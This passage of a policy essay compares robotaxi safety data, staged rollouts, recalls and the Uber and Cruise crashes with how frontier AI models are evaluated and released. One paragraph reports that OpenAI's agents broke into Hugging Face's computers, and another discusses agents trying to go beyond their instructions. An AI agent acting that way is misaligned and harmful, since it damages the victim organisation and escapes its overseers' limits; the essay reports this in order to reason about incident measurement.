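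Bauranov notes that the federal order doesn't cover near misses, sensor failures or cases where a remote worker has to take over. Tesla also redacts the descriptions in its reports, so outsiders can't read what happened. American pilots and controllers have had a system since 1976 for reporting close calls confidentially and without fear of punishment, but robotaxi companies have no equivalent.

Remote assistance is even harder to assess. Zipper describes workers who monitor the cars and sometimes take control, whereas Waymo describes workers who give a car more information when it meets something unusual. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's programme followed industry standards, but the journalist Junko Yoshida points out that the public doesn't know how many workers there are for each car. Missy Cummings suspects the remote workers played a part when Waymo's cars stopped all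 over San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

The crash rate measures the whole service, so it already includes any benefit from the workers who help the cars. The rate might rise if the company added cars faster than workers, or if too many cars needed help at once. Anyone using today's rate to predict the safety of a fleet five times as large would need to know how often the cars need help.

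Even for robotaxis, the data cover crashes well but not the warning signs that precede them. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said the current system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Reading hundreds of crash descriptions by hand won't work for a much bigger fleet.

### Why the method fails for most AI harm

AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the mile as a measure of exposure. They could count users, conversations, completed tasks or tokens, but each would give a different rate of harm. If they counted tokens, a long, harmless story would count as more exposure than a short answer about mixing medicines. Some miles are also more dangerous than others, but researchers can compare miles driven in similar places and on similar types of road.

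The human baseline is just as unclear. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. The chatbot could be worse than the doctor and much better than doing nothing. Researchers can't tell whether it has caused harm on balance unless they know what its users would have done instead.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to trace to its cause than harm from a robotaxi. A chatbot's user decides whether to follow its advice, often after hearing from other people too. If the advice delays a cancer diagnosis by six months, the patient and the doctor may never connect the delay to the advice. In a robotaxi crash, the sensors record what happened and the injured person usually knows who hit them.

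Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and 7 million of them would die within a year anyway. If its medical advice killed another 1,000, total deaths among its users would rise by about 0.014 percent. Nobody could detect that rise in national death statistics, but 1,000 deaths caused by robotaxis would be impossible to overlook.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that AI in the physical world has no refresh button, so a company has to live with the consequences of a mistake. A chatbot's user can often ask again after a bad answer, but this only helps if the user notices the error, and the most harmful errors may be the ones that look convincing.

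Incident databases can't solve these problems. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, by self-driving miles in California. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, which implies about 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles. Neither the number of incidents nor the rate shows a statistically significant trend.

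The paper acknowledges that its incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, whereas its miles come only from California. Its mileage also appears far too low, peaking at 1.05 million miles a month in August 2023. Teoh and colleagues cite figures of 18.5 million driverless miles for Waymo in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, or about 1.5 million a month. The paper's series probably leaves out much of Waymo's commercial driving. Its rate of incidents per mile is therefore unreliable, even though exposure is measured better for self-driving cars than for almost any other AI product.

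The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and the EU cover a narrower set of events. They could expose dangerous events that a company would have preferred to keep quiet. But a developer can only report incidents it knows about, and a list of serious incidents doesn't show the rate at which they occur.

Some AI harm resembles a crash. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim has a reason to investigate, and its computers may have recorded the intrusion. The difference between the two industries is therefore partly a difference between kinds of harm, since break-ins and collisions are easier to trace than bad advice and near misses.

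Tracing a single break-in still doesn't show how often agents attempt one. To show that, a developer would have to publish how many tasks its agents carried out with internet access and how many times they tried to go beyond their instructions. Developers probably have much of this information already. A leading company may publish such figures voluntarily when the results are good, as Waymo has, but Waymo's competitors haven't, so regulators probably shouldn't count on voluntary disclosure.

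This method does not work for the rarest and worst outcomes. Four years without an AI catastrophe would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the average rate was below three in four years. Even that bound assumes the models stay the same, but a new model may be far more capable than the last. Koopman's argument for restarting the count after an update is therefore stronger for AI than for cars. Estimates of catastrophic risk, such as those in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, depend on expert judgement because no count is available.

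Lesson 4 therefore holds for robotaxi injuries but gives no firm answer yet on robotaxi deaths. It can also work for an AI system with one well-defined job. A hospital, for example, could count the scans that a program reads, compare its mistakes with those of radiologists, and track the patients' outcomes. But for a general-purpose model, a low number of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

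### What a year's delay would cost

According to Lesson 7, rules that hold back a safer system lead to deaths. The R Street Institute calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The robotaxi figures make it possible to estimate how many injuries a delay would cause.

Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over about 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, or 3.1 fewer per million miles. Its total mileage rose from 220 million at the end of March to 271 million at the end of June, a pace of about 200 million miles a year. If human drivers covered that distance instead, there would be about 620 more injury crashes a year, including about 40 with serious injuries or deaths.

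This estimate is probably too high, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and people driving their own cars wouldn't drive all of those miles. If human drivers drove only half of the 200 million miles, a year's delay would lead to about 240 more injury crashes, including about 20 serious ones. The number would be smaller still if some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

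Koopman makes the related point that convenient robotaxis could increase total driving. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but Waymo's own crash rates don't support this. One human-driven mile carries the same risk of an injury crash as about 5.6 Waymo miles. The number of crashes therefore depends on how many human-driven miles each Waymo mile replaces, and a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride may add risk.

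The number of lives at stake is much smaller at the current scale. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about two deaths over 200 million miles. Even a perfect robotaxi fleet of Waymo's size could not prevent more deaths than that in a year, unless its cars drive in places that are more dangerous than average. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars, about five times its October fleet, and they drive as much and as safely as today's, delay would cause about five times as much harm each year.

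From 2018 to 2024, 278,000 people died on American roads. To prevent 1 percent of those deaths, robotaxis would have had to replace about 222 billion human-driven miles without a single death, which is more than 4,000 times the distance Waymo drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. No change in the law could plausibly have produced enough robotaxis to drive that far in that time.

The argument for avoiding delay becomes stronger as the fleet grows. A RAND study cited by Waymo modelled deploying cars that are slightly safer than human drivers now against waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early deployment could prevent more harm. The finding supports lesson 7 once a company has shown that its cars are safer, and the injury data suggest that Waymo has done so on city streets. It doesn't support letting an untested competitor skip the tests, or letting Waymo back onto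 freeways before it has fixed a known fault.

Nobody can make the same estimate for frontier AI. It would require comparing the benefit and harm of each use with what people do now, and forecasting how much use a delay would prevent. It would also have to include the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a small change in that chance could outweigh everything else.

Delaying a general-purpose model could still do harm, for instance by holding up a medical discovery. Developers who rely on lesson 7 should therefore identify a particular use, show that the model does it better than the people or tools it would replace, and explain why patients or customers can't benefit from that use without a full release.

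## How fast and how far each product spreads, and what it costs

A fault or a needless delay does more damage when more people use the product. Robotaxis spread much more slowly than frontier AI even though they need less capital, so their capital needs can't fully explain their slow spread, as people often claim. It helps to separate the cost of building a working system from the cost of serving one more customer with it.

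### What Waymo adds in each city

Waymo starts in a new city by having people drive its cars, a phase it announced for Sacramento in February (Waymo, 2026). It then compares its software's driving there with an established baseline, adapts the software to local conditions where necessary, and tests the changes in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) claims that each new city needs fewer adaptations. Waymo also uses high-definition maps, which some rivals consider unnecessary, according to Axios. Cold cities need extra work. Before opening in Denver, Waymo did winter training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, Quartz (2026) reports.

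Waymo opens its service in a new city to employees first, then to some of the public, then to everyone. On 8 July, Waymo (2026) said it was about to start employee rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and all four cities had public riders by mid-September. The Las Vegas service covered about 24 square miles when it opened, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. San Antonio took longer. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo admitted a limited number of riders there at the start of 2026, recalled vehicles in May after floodwater washed one off a road, and had opened to everyone by October.

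Each city also needs a depot, chargers and technicians, as the trade newsletter avfleettech points out. Waymo starts with dozens of cars and aims for hundreds, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026).

Morgan Stanley estimates that the Ojai, which Waymo designed specifically for robotaxi service, costs roughly $125,000, compared with $200,000 for the Jaguar it replaces, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. Sherwood News splits the $125,000 into about $38,000 for the base car and $85,000 for the self-driving equipment. The Next Web also reports that the equipment is expected to cost less than $20,000, which is hard to reconcile with the $125,000 total.

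At $125,000 each, 50 cars cost about $6 million and 300 cost about $38 million. Waymo doesn't publish what it spends on depots, staff and testing in each city, so the full cost of launching in a city is unknown. It can afford more cars, though. It raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, its first debt (Jayaprakash, *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion*). Together, those sums would pay for 168,000 Ojais, about forty times the current fleet.

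The car's purchase price also adds only modestly to the cost of each ride. About 4,000 cars provide 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 125 per car. If an Ojai provided that many rides a week for five years, its purchase price would come to about $4 a ride.

The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). That is about $315 per ride, based on some 6.5 million rides. The loss includes research, expansion and several other businesses, so $315 isn't the cost of a ride, but the loss suggests that buying cars is a small part of the expense.

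Revenue at Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, is a poor measure of Waymo's growth. It was $388 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week* (2024), and fell to $372 million two years later, although Waymo's weekly rides had more than tripled.

### What an AI developer pays to build and to serve

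Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus for its planned share sale, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to separate the cost of serving users from other computing costs. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to free use of its Claude models, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

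Revenue over the same six months was $16.29 billion, so Anthropic spent an average of about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid. Someone who runs coding agents all day costs far more to serve than someone who asks for a recipe. Serving costs leave Anthropic with 85 cents of each dollar, and reseller fees and marketing reduce that to 66 cents.

Research, training and internal use therefore cost Anthropic about $3 billion a quarter in computing, which isn't vastly more than the quarterly loss of Alphabet's division. The gap is much larger in future commitments. Anthropic has signed computing deals worth roughly $800 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. International Business Times UK reports that even Alphabet's capital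 spending exceeded its operating cash flow in the third quarter, by $9.1 billion. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

These commitments could make it harder for a developer to slow down. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceX's AI business is more flexible, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But large bills don't rule out a delay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

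Anthropic's accounts also bear on whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research or from customer service. In Gan's model, customers lose less if it comes from capability research, provided that research uses more than 64 percent of the total. Gan argues that Anthropic exceeds this threshold because at least 73 percent of its spending goes to something other than paying customers. Excluding free users, that share could be as low as 66 percent, and it would still include safety research and internal use, so capability research alone could be above or below 64 percent.

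### From 2009 to 500,000 rides a week

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took about fifteen years to reach 50,000 paid rides a week and little more than two to multiply that by ten. It was giving about 50,000 a week in early 2024, and passed 100,000 that August and 150,000 by the end of October. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to Waymo (2026). It was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 and more than 500,000 before the summer.

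Growth may have slowed since. Waymo aimed for one million rides a week by the end of 2026, but the figure cited in December was still "more than 500,000". Demand doesn't seem to be the problem, since tens of thousands of people in each of Denver, San Diego and Tampa had signed up before the September openings there, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

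ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and has reached about 1.2 billion weekly users. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so a fairer comparison is six years for Waymo against four for ChatGPT. Using Waymo's full seventeen years would count its research years but not the almost seven years OpenAI existed before it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT still spread far more widely in less time, and one weekly user may ask it dozens of questions.

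### Tesla's fleet in Texas

Tesla's recent expansion suggests that slow growth is partly a choice. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, but had only 42 vehicles on the Texas register when the state first published it in late May 2026. *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026), an AI-assisted article from the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, reports that the total rose from 739 vehicles on 9 October to 1,556 on 25 November. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs on one day in that period. It had overtaken Waymo earlier in November, by 1,302 vehicles to 1,297, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026).

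The cost of the cars can't have been a serious obstacle. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla is offering the Cybercab to some private buyers for $29,990. At that price, 1,500 of them would cost about $45 million, though the cost of making them may differ.

A shortage of Cybercabs doesn't explain the slow start either, because Tesla has for years mass-produced the Model Y, which makes up nearly half of the registered fleet. Electrek, an outsider to the company's decisions, argued earlier this year that safety was holding Tesla back more than cost. But Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, also described the pace as a decision. He said Tesla was building Cybercabs as fast as the service needed them, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys*.

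The register may overstate the expansion, because it doesn't show how many rides the cars give, where they operate or whether a safety worker is on board, as Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) points out. Few newcomers could copy Tesla anyway, because it already had car factories. But regulators shouldn't rely on the cost of cars to keep every fleet small. A cap like the one Nevada set for Tesla would be more dependable.

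### How many failures happen before a fix

Slow growth makes a product safer mainly by limiting how often a fault can recur before somebody fixes it. The number of failures before a fix is the failure rate times the uses per week times the weeks until the fix. The table assumes one failure in every 100,000 uses.

| Weeks until the fix | Robotaxis, 500,000 trips a week | Chatbot, 1.2 billion uses a week |
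|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 48,000 |
| 26 | 130 | 312,000 |

The example assumes that the fault is equally common in both products, that every car and every conversation runs the faulty version, and that each person uses the chatbot only once a week, which is certainly an underestimate. It also ignores severity, counting a bad recipe and a car in a closed freeway lane as one failure each.

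If a robotaxi fault and a chatbot fault last equally long, the chatbot fault causes 2,400 times as many failures. The difference grows if the chatbot fault takes longer to notice. A robotaxi fault that lasts one week causes 5 failures, while a chatbot fault that lasts half a year causes 312,000.

Wide use can also help a company notice a fault sooner. Suppose a company recognises a fault after five reports. If people report every robotaxi failure, this takes five failures, or one week. If they report only one chatbot failure in a thousand, it takes 5,000 failures, but a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly uses reaches that number in about three days. The number of failures before the company recognises the fault depends on how visible the fault is, not on how many people use the product. The number of users matters while engineers work on the fix, because each week adds 5 robotaxi failures or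 12,000 chatbot failures.

A small first stage can therefore miss a fault that people rarely report. If the developer gives the chatbot to only 1 percent of its users, the fault causes 120 failures a week, and five reports take about 42 weeks to arrive. If the developer released the chatbot to everyone after a month, it would probably have received no reports by then.

A small robotaxi launch can also miss rare faults. Fifty cars in a new city give about 6,250 rides a week at Waymo's average per car, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 rides would appear about once every 16 weeks. Waymo usually opens a city to everyone sooner than that. The first weeks can reveal common faults, but evidence about rare ones has to come from other cities, simulation or deliberate tests.

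### What limits a worldwide release

AI developers don't always release a model to everyone at once. Google is initially restricting access to Gemini 4 Carbon, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, described Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another model, Wonder, as still in their evaluation periods. Governments can also keep a product out of their countries, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks.

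Computing power is also scarce. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Chips limit an AI service somewhat as cars limit a robotaxi fleet, but one data centre can serve people in many countries, not just those nearby. A developer short of chips can also accept every user and give each one less computing power. Scarcity therefore limits total use more than it limits the number of places a model reaches.

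An AI developer can lift its restrictions on access overnight, just as Tesla can put hundreds of extra cars on the road, so limited access protects the public only while the company or a rule keeps it in place.

### Whether a short lead is worth more in AI

A robotaxi company that loses one city can still win others, and it can enter a city where a rival already operates. Tesla opened in San Antonio on 9 November, soon after Waymo opened its service there to everyone. Tesla's zone extends to the outer ring road in the north of the city, while Waymo's stays inside the inner one.

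A passenger in San Antonio can switch companies by opening another app, so robotaxi customers aren't obviously more loyal than AI customers. The first company in a city has an advantage because its cars and depot are already in place, and sometimes because it has local deals. In Las Vegas, for example, Waymo has a dedicated pick-up area at the Raiders' football stadium.

AI customers can switch suppliers without waiting for the new one to reach their city. Many Anthropic customers pay only for what they use, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models while competing with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue last year, and that many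 of its largest customers aren't tied to long contracts.

But most of them don't seem to be leaving. The Indian Express reports that by September, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with Anthropic, even after allowing for those who left. A company can spend more with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this doesn't show that they are loyal.

The lead in model quality changes quickly. In thezvi's judgement, Anthropic fell behind in practical quality in the third quarter and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. Its revenue still rose by 45 percent that quarter, to $16.8 billion. If a developer can fall behind, keep growing and catch up within months, losing one round doesn't do it much harm, and enmity, as the term is used in the race models, is low.

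But even a brief lead can be worth a lot because the market is so large. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the best model raised its sales by a tenth, each week in the lead would bring in about an extra $130 million. According to MATR, Goldman Sachs expects the whole American robotaxi market to be worth about $3 billion next year, less than three weeks of Anthropic's sales. A lead is worth less if the company has no spare chips to serve the customers it attracts.

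A lead could be worth far more if AI starts to improve AI. Anthropic's core plan, as thezvi reads its prospectus, is to make this happen, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's recovery this autumn suggests that leads don't yet compound enough to shut a rival out, but that could change as models do more of the research.

Global markets therefore increase the pressure to release each model quickly, but so far no developer has captured the whole market. Robotaxi companies have less reason to rush into any one city, though one could still cut corners to enter many cities before its rivals.

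### Taking a product back

A robotaxi company can stop a service faster than it can fix its software. Waymo took about two weeks to update its whole fleet in June, but it stopped freeway rides in every market on the day of California's order in November.

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can act at least as fast. It can replace the model with an earlier version, and every user gets that version with the next request. Switching back may break products that customers built on the newer model. It also doesn't undo the newer model's work, so faulty code the model wrote last month stays in a customer's software until someone finds it.

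Private ownership could make robotaxis harder to withdraw from service. Tesla's Cybercab buyers must pay $299 a month for the self-driving software and accept strict rules against modification and resale. Those terms probably let Tesla keep control of the software, but switching off a car that its owner needs to get to work would be harder than taking one of Tesla's own cars out of service.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later release a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. People who keep the old copy may never get the fix, and they can retrain that copy to remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights does let researchers examine the model and keeps users from depending on a single supplier. A developer can keep some of the protection of staged release by hosting the model for several months before publishing the weights, but it will learn little in that time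 about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

### Does expanding in steps work?

Lesson 3, to expand in steps and let the evidence from each justify the next, holds for robotaxis when the early steps resemble the later ones. Waymo's small launches limited the number of people at risk while its software was new to a city, but they didn't expose every serious fault. The San Antonio flood came months after Waymo carried its first riders, and Waymo had offered freeway rides for five months before the failures that led to the June recall. It had learned little about either danger from driving in ordinary weather and open lanes. Waymo also had to pause service in five cities after a software patch failed to keep its cars out of standing water, The Next Web reports.

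For AI, the choice of first users matters as much as their number. Giving cybersecurity experts early access to Gemini 4 Carbon can show how well it finds weaknesses in software, and may give defenders time to repair them. Early access for experts shows much less about what criminals would do with the model. Before a wider release, Google would need tests in which skilled people try to misuse it.

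Each step also costs an AI developer more than it costs Waymo. If a week in the lead is worth $130 million, a two-month trial puts more than $1 billion of sales at risk. Waymo, by contrast, may have no rival in the city it is opening slowly. AI developers will be tempted to shorten their trials when a competitor is close, unless the same minimum trial length applies to all of them.

The lesson therefore carries over to hosted models for faults that are common or easy to notice. If faults are rare or hidden, a first month without reported problems is weak evidence that a wider release is safe. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so the evidence that releasing them is safe has to be complete beforehand.

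## What happened to robotaxi companies and their rivals after serious failures

Waymo has withdrawn services and recalled cars, and it has kept operating. Uber and Cruise each had a crash that people now remember as the start of their robotaxi program's decline, and neither company develops robotaxis today. But Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after its crash, and Cruise lasted 14 months, so something besides the crashes may have ended the programs. This matters because people usually cite the two companies as evidence that hiding an incident hurts a company more than the incident itself (lesson 5) and that careless competitors drop out (lesson 6).

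### Uber's fatal test in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

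The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators encountered such pedestrians and were trained to handle them. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times.

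The software detected 1.2 seconds before the crash that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that would only soften the crash. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. When a British research group later recreated the situation with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

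That left only the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

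Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine, so it knew about the problem before the crash.

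In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two. Uber's decision is the clearest sign in either case that a company gave up a precaution to move faster, which fits lesson 1. The NTSB didn't find that pressure from rivals was the reason.

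Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. By then it had reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay and set up a safety department. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, its new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

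In May 2019, Uber expected to need another four or five years to put a complete safety management system in place. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

### Cruise's collision and the morning after

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

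Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), found that an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and that more than 100 employees had received the information before Cruise first met with officials.

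Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders were intent on correcting them. They planned to brief officials by playing a 45-second video of the whole accident and answering any questions. The following table shows what happened at the briefings on 3 October.

| Audience | What they saw | Did Cruise discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | The video, with connection problems | No |
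| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The video without the dragging, which failed to play; Cruise sent a full copy that day | No |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; Cruise provided a full copy on 13 October | No |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; Cruise provided the video on 19 October | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The whole video, several times | Yes, after the officials asked |
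| Journalists | A clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman | No |

DMV officials remember a video that ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that a poor connection had kept the officials from seeing the end. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged someone. Two people told the lawyers they had heard that a Cruise employee was relieved afterwards, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

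The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, though the company could still test with a person at the wheel. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether the fleet could respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge that risk. GM reported its quarterly earnings the same day (Fortune, 2024).

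Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city, recalled 950 cars and, in December, cut 24 percent of its workforce.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence didn't establish any intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to the police, which a company trying to hide the dragging is unlikely to have done. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview any of the regulators.

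That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the charge Cruise admitted ten months later. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. NHTSA's rules required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's report on 3 October left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the accident. Poor connections may explain why officials missed part of a video, but they don't explain these omissions.

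The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash* (2024) reported in November that Cruise had agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA had imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty two months earlier, and Cruise had also offered the state $75,000 to settle the CPUC's complaint. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case after three years if Cruise ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. They considered that Cruise had published its internal investigation, shared confidential legal documents and parted with the employees responsible.

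There is less evidence that Cruise risked safety because it was racing to grow. Cruise was seeking permission to expand its San Francisco fleet at the time of the crash. On 16 October, a DMV official suggested to a Cruise employee that the department wanted to settle questions about the accident before discussing those plans. That gave Cruise a motive to play down the crash, though nothing shows that anybody acted on it. Quinn Emanuel didn't assess whether the cars were safe or whether Cruise had expanded too fast, so its report isn't evidence that competition with Waymo made Cruise careless on the road.

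### Why General Motors stopped paying

On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxis. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to build up the business. GM planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance for private cars. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reports that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

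GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, once predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Traffic Technology Today, which also reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts GM's investment at only $2.4 billion and Cruise's operating losses at $10 billion or more, on revenue of less than $500 million. The larger investment figure may therefore be a count of losses.

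### What happened to their rivals

After the death in Tempe, Arizona suspended Uber's testing but not anyone else's. When the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, it criticised the state for still having no process to review the safety of a company's tests before they started. Developers' safety self-assessments to NHTSA were also still voluntary. The death didn't close the market to Uber's competitor Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. Federal crash reporting became compulsory for the whole industry in 2021.

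Waymo grew quickly after California suspended Cruise, despite a month-long hold on its own expansion early in 2024. Its paid rides roughly tripled between May and the end of October that year, to 150,000 a week. Waymo probably picked up some of Cruise's passengers in San Francisco, but its growth also came from other cities and more cars.

Cruise's passengers can't account for much of Waymo's size today. If each of the 950 cars that Cruise recalled had given as many rides as a Waymo car does now, about 125 a week, they would have given about 119,000 rides a week, less than a quarter of Waymo's current 500,000. Even that estimate is generous, because some of Cruise's cars were probably for testing. In the terms of the race models, Cruise's failure left its rivals a prize, but a modest one compared with the market still to be won.

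Tesla and Zoox had no paying robotaxi passengers when either crash happened, so they had no service to slow down and were not in a position to gain customers. Cruise's exit removed a future competitor for both. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, six months after GM's announcement.

The Cruise case didn't lead to a lasting clampdown on other robotaxi companies either. NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting thresholds in June 2025. California's new rules of April 2026 applied to every company, but they also allowed the partial restriction that left Waymo's cars on city streets this November.

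### Harm, concealment or money

The harm its car caused explains why Uber stopped testing in Arizona. The state acted eight days after the death, and the NTSB did not accuse Uber of hiding anything in its findings. Harm also partly explains Cruise's suspension, because the car's behaviour was one of the DMV's two reasons. Harm explains the companies' exits from the business less well. Uber was testing again within nine months and kept its self-driving unit for two years after that.

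The evidence that concealment made the consequences worse comes from Cruise, whose omission was the DMV's other reason for suspending its permits. The omission also made recovery harder, because Cruise had to explain why it hadn't provided complete data at first, as well as show that it had fixed the car, before the DMV would consider restoring the permits. An honest account on 3 October might have led to a shorter suspension, but it might not have prevented one. The car had dragged an injured woman along the street, and the DMV would still have needed to know whether Cruise's other cars would do the same.

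GM said it left the robotaxi business for financial reasons, and the figures support this. Cruise's two federal fines and its offer to the state come to about $2.1 million, less than GM expected to save in one day by leaving. GM still had money but preferred to spend it on something else. Ford and Volkswagen made the same choice about Argo AI, a self-driving company they backed, which closed in October 2022 without a comparable crash or scandal.

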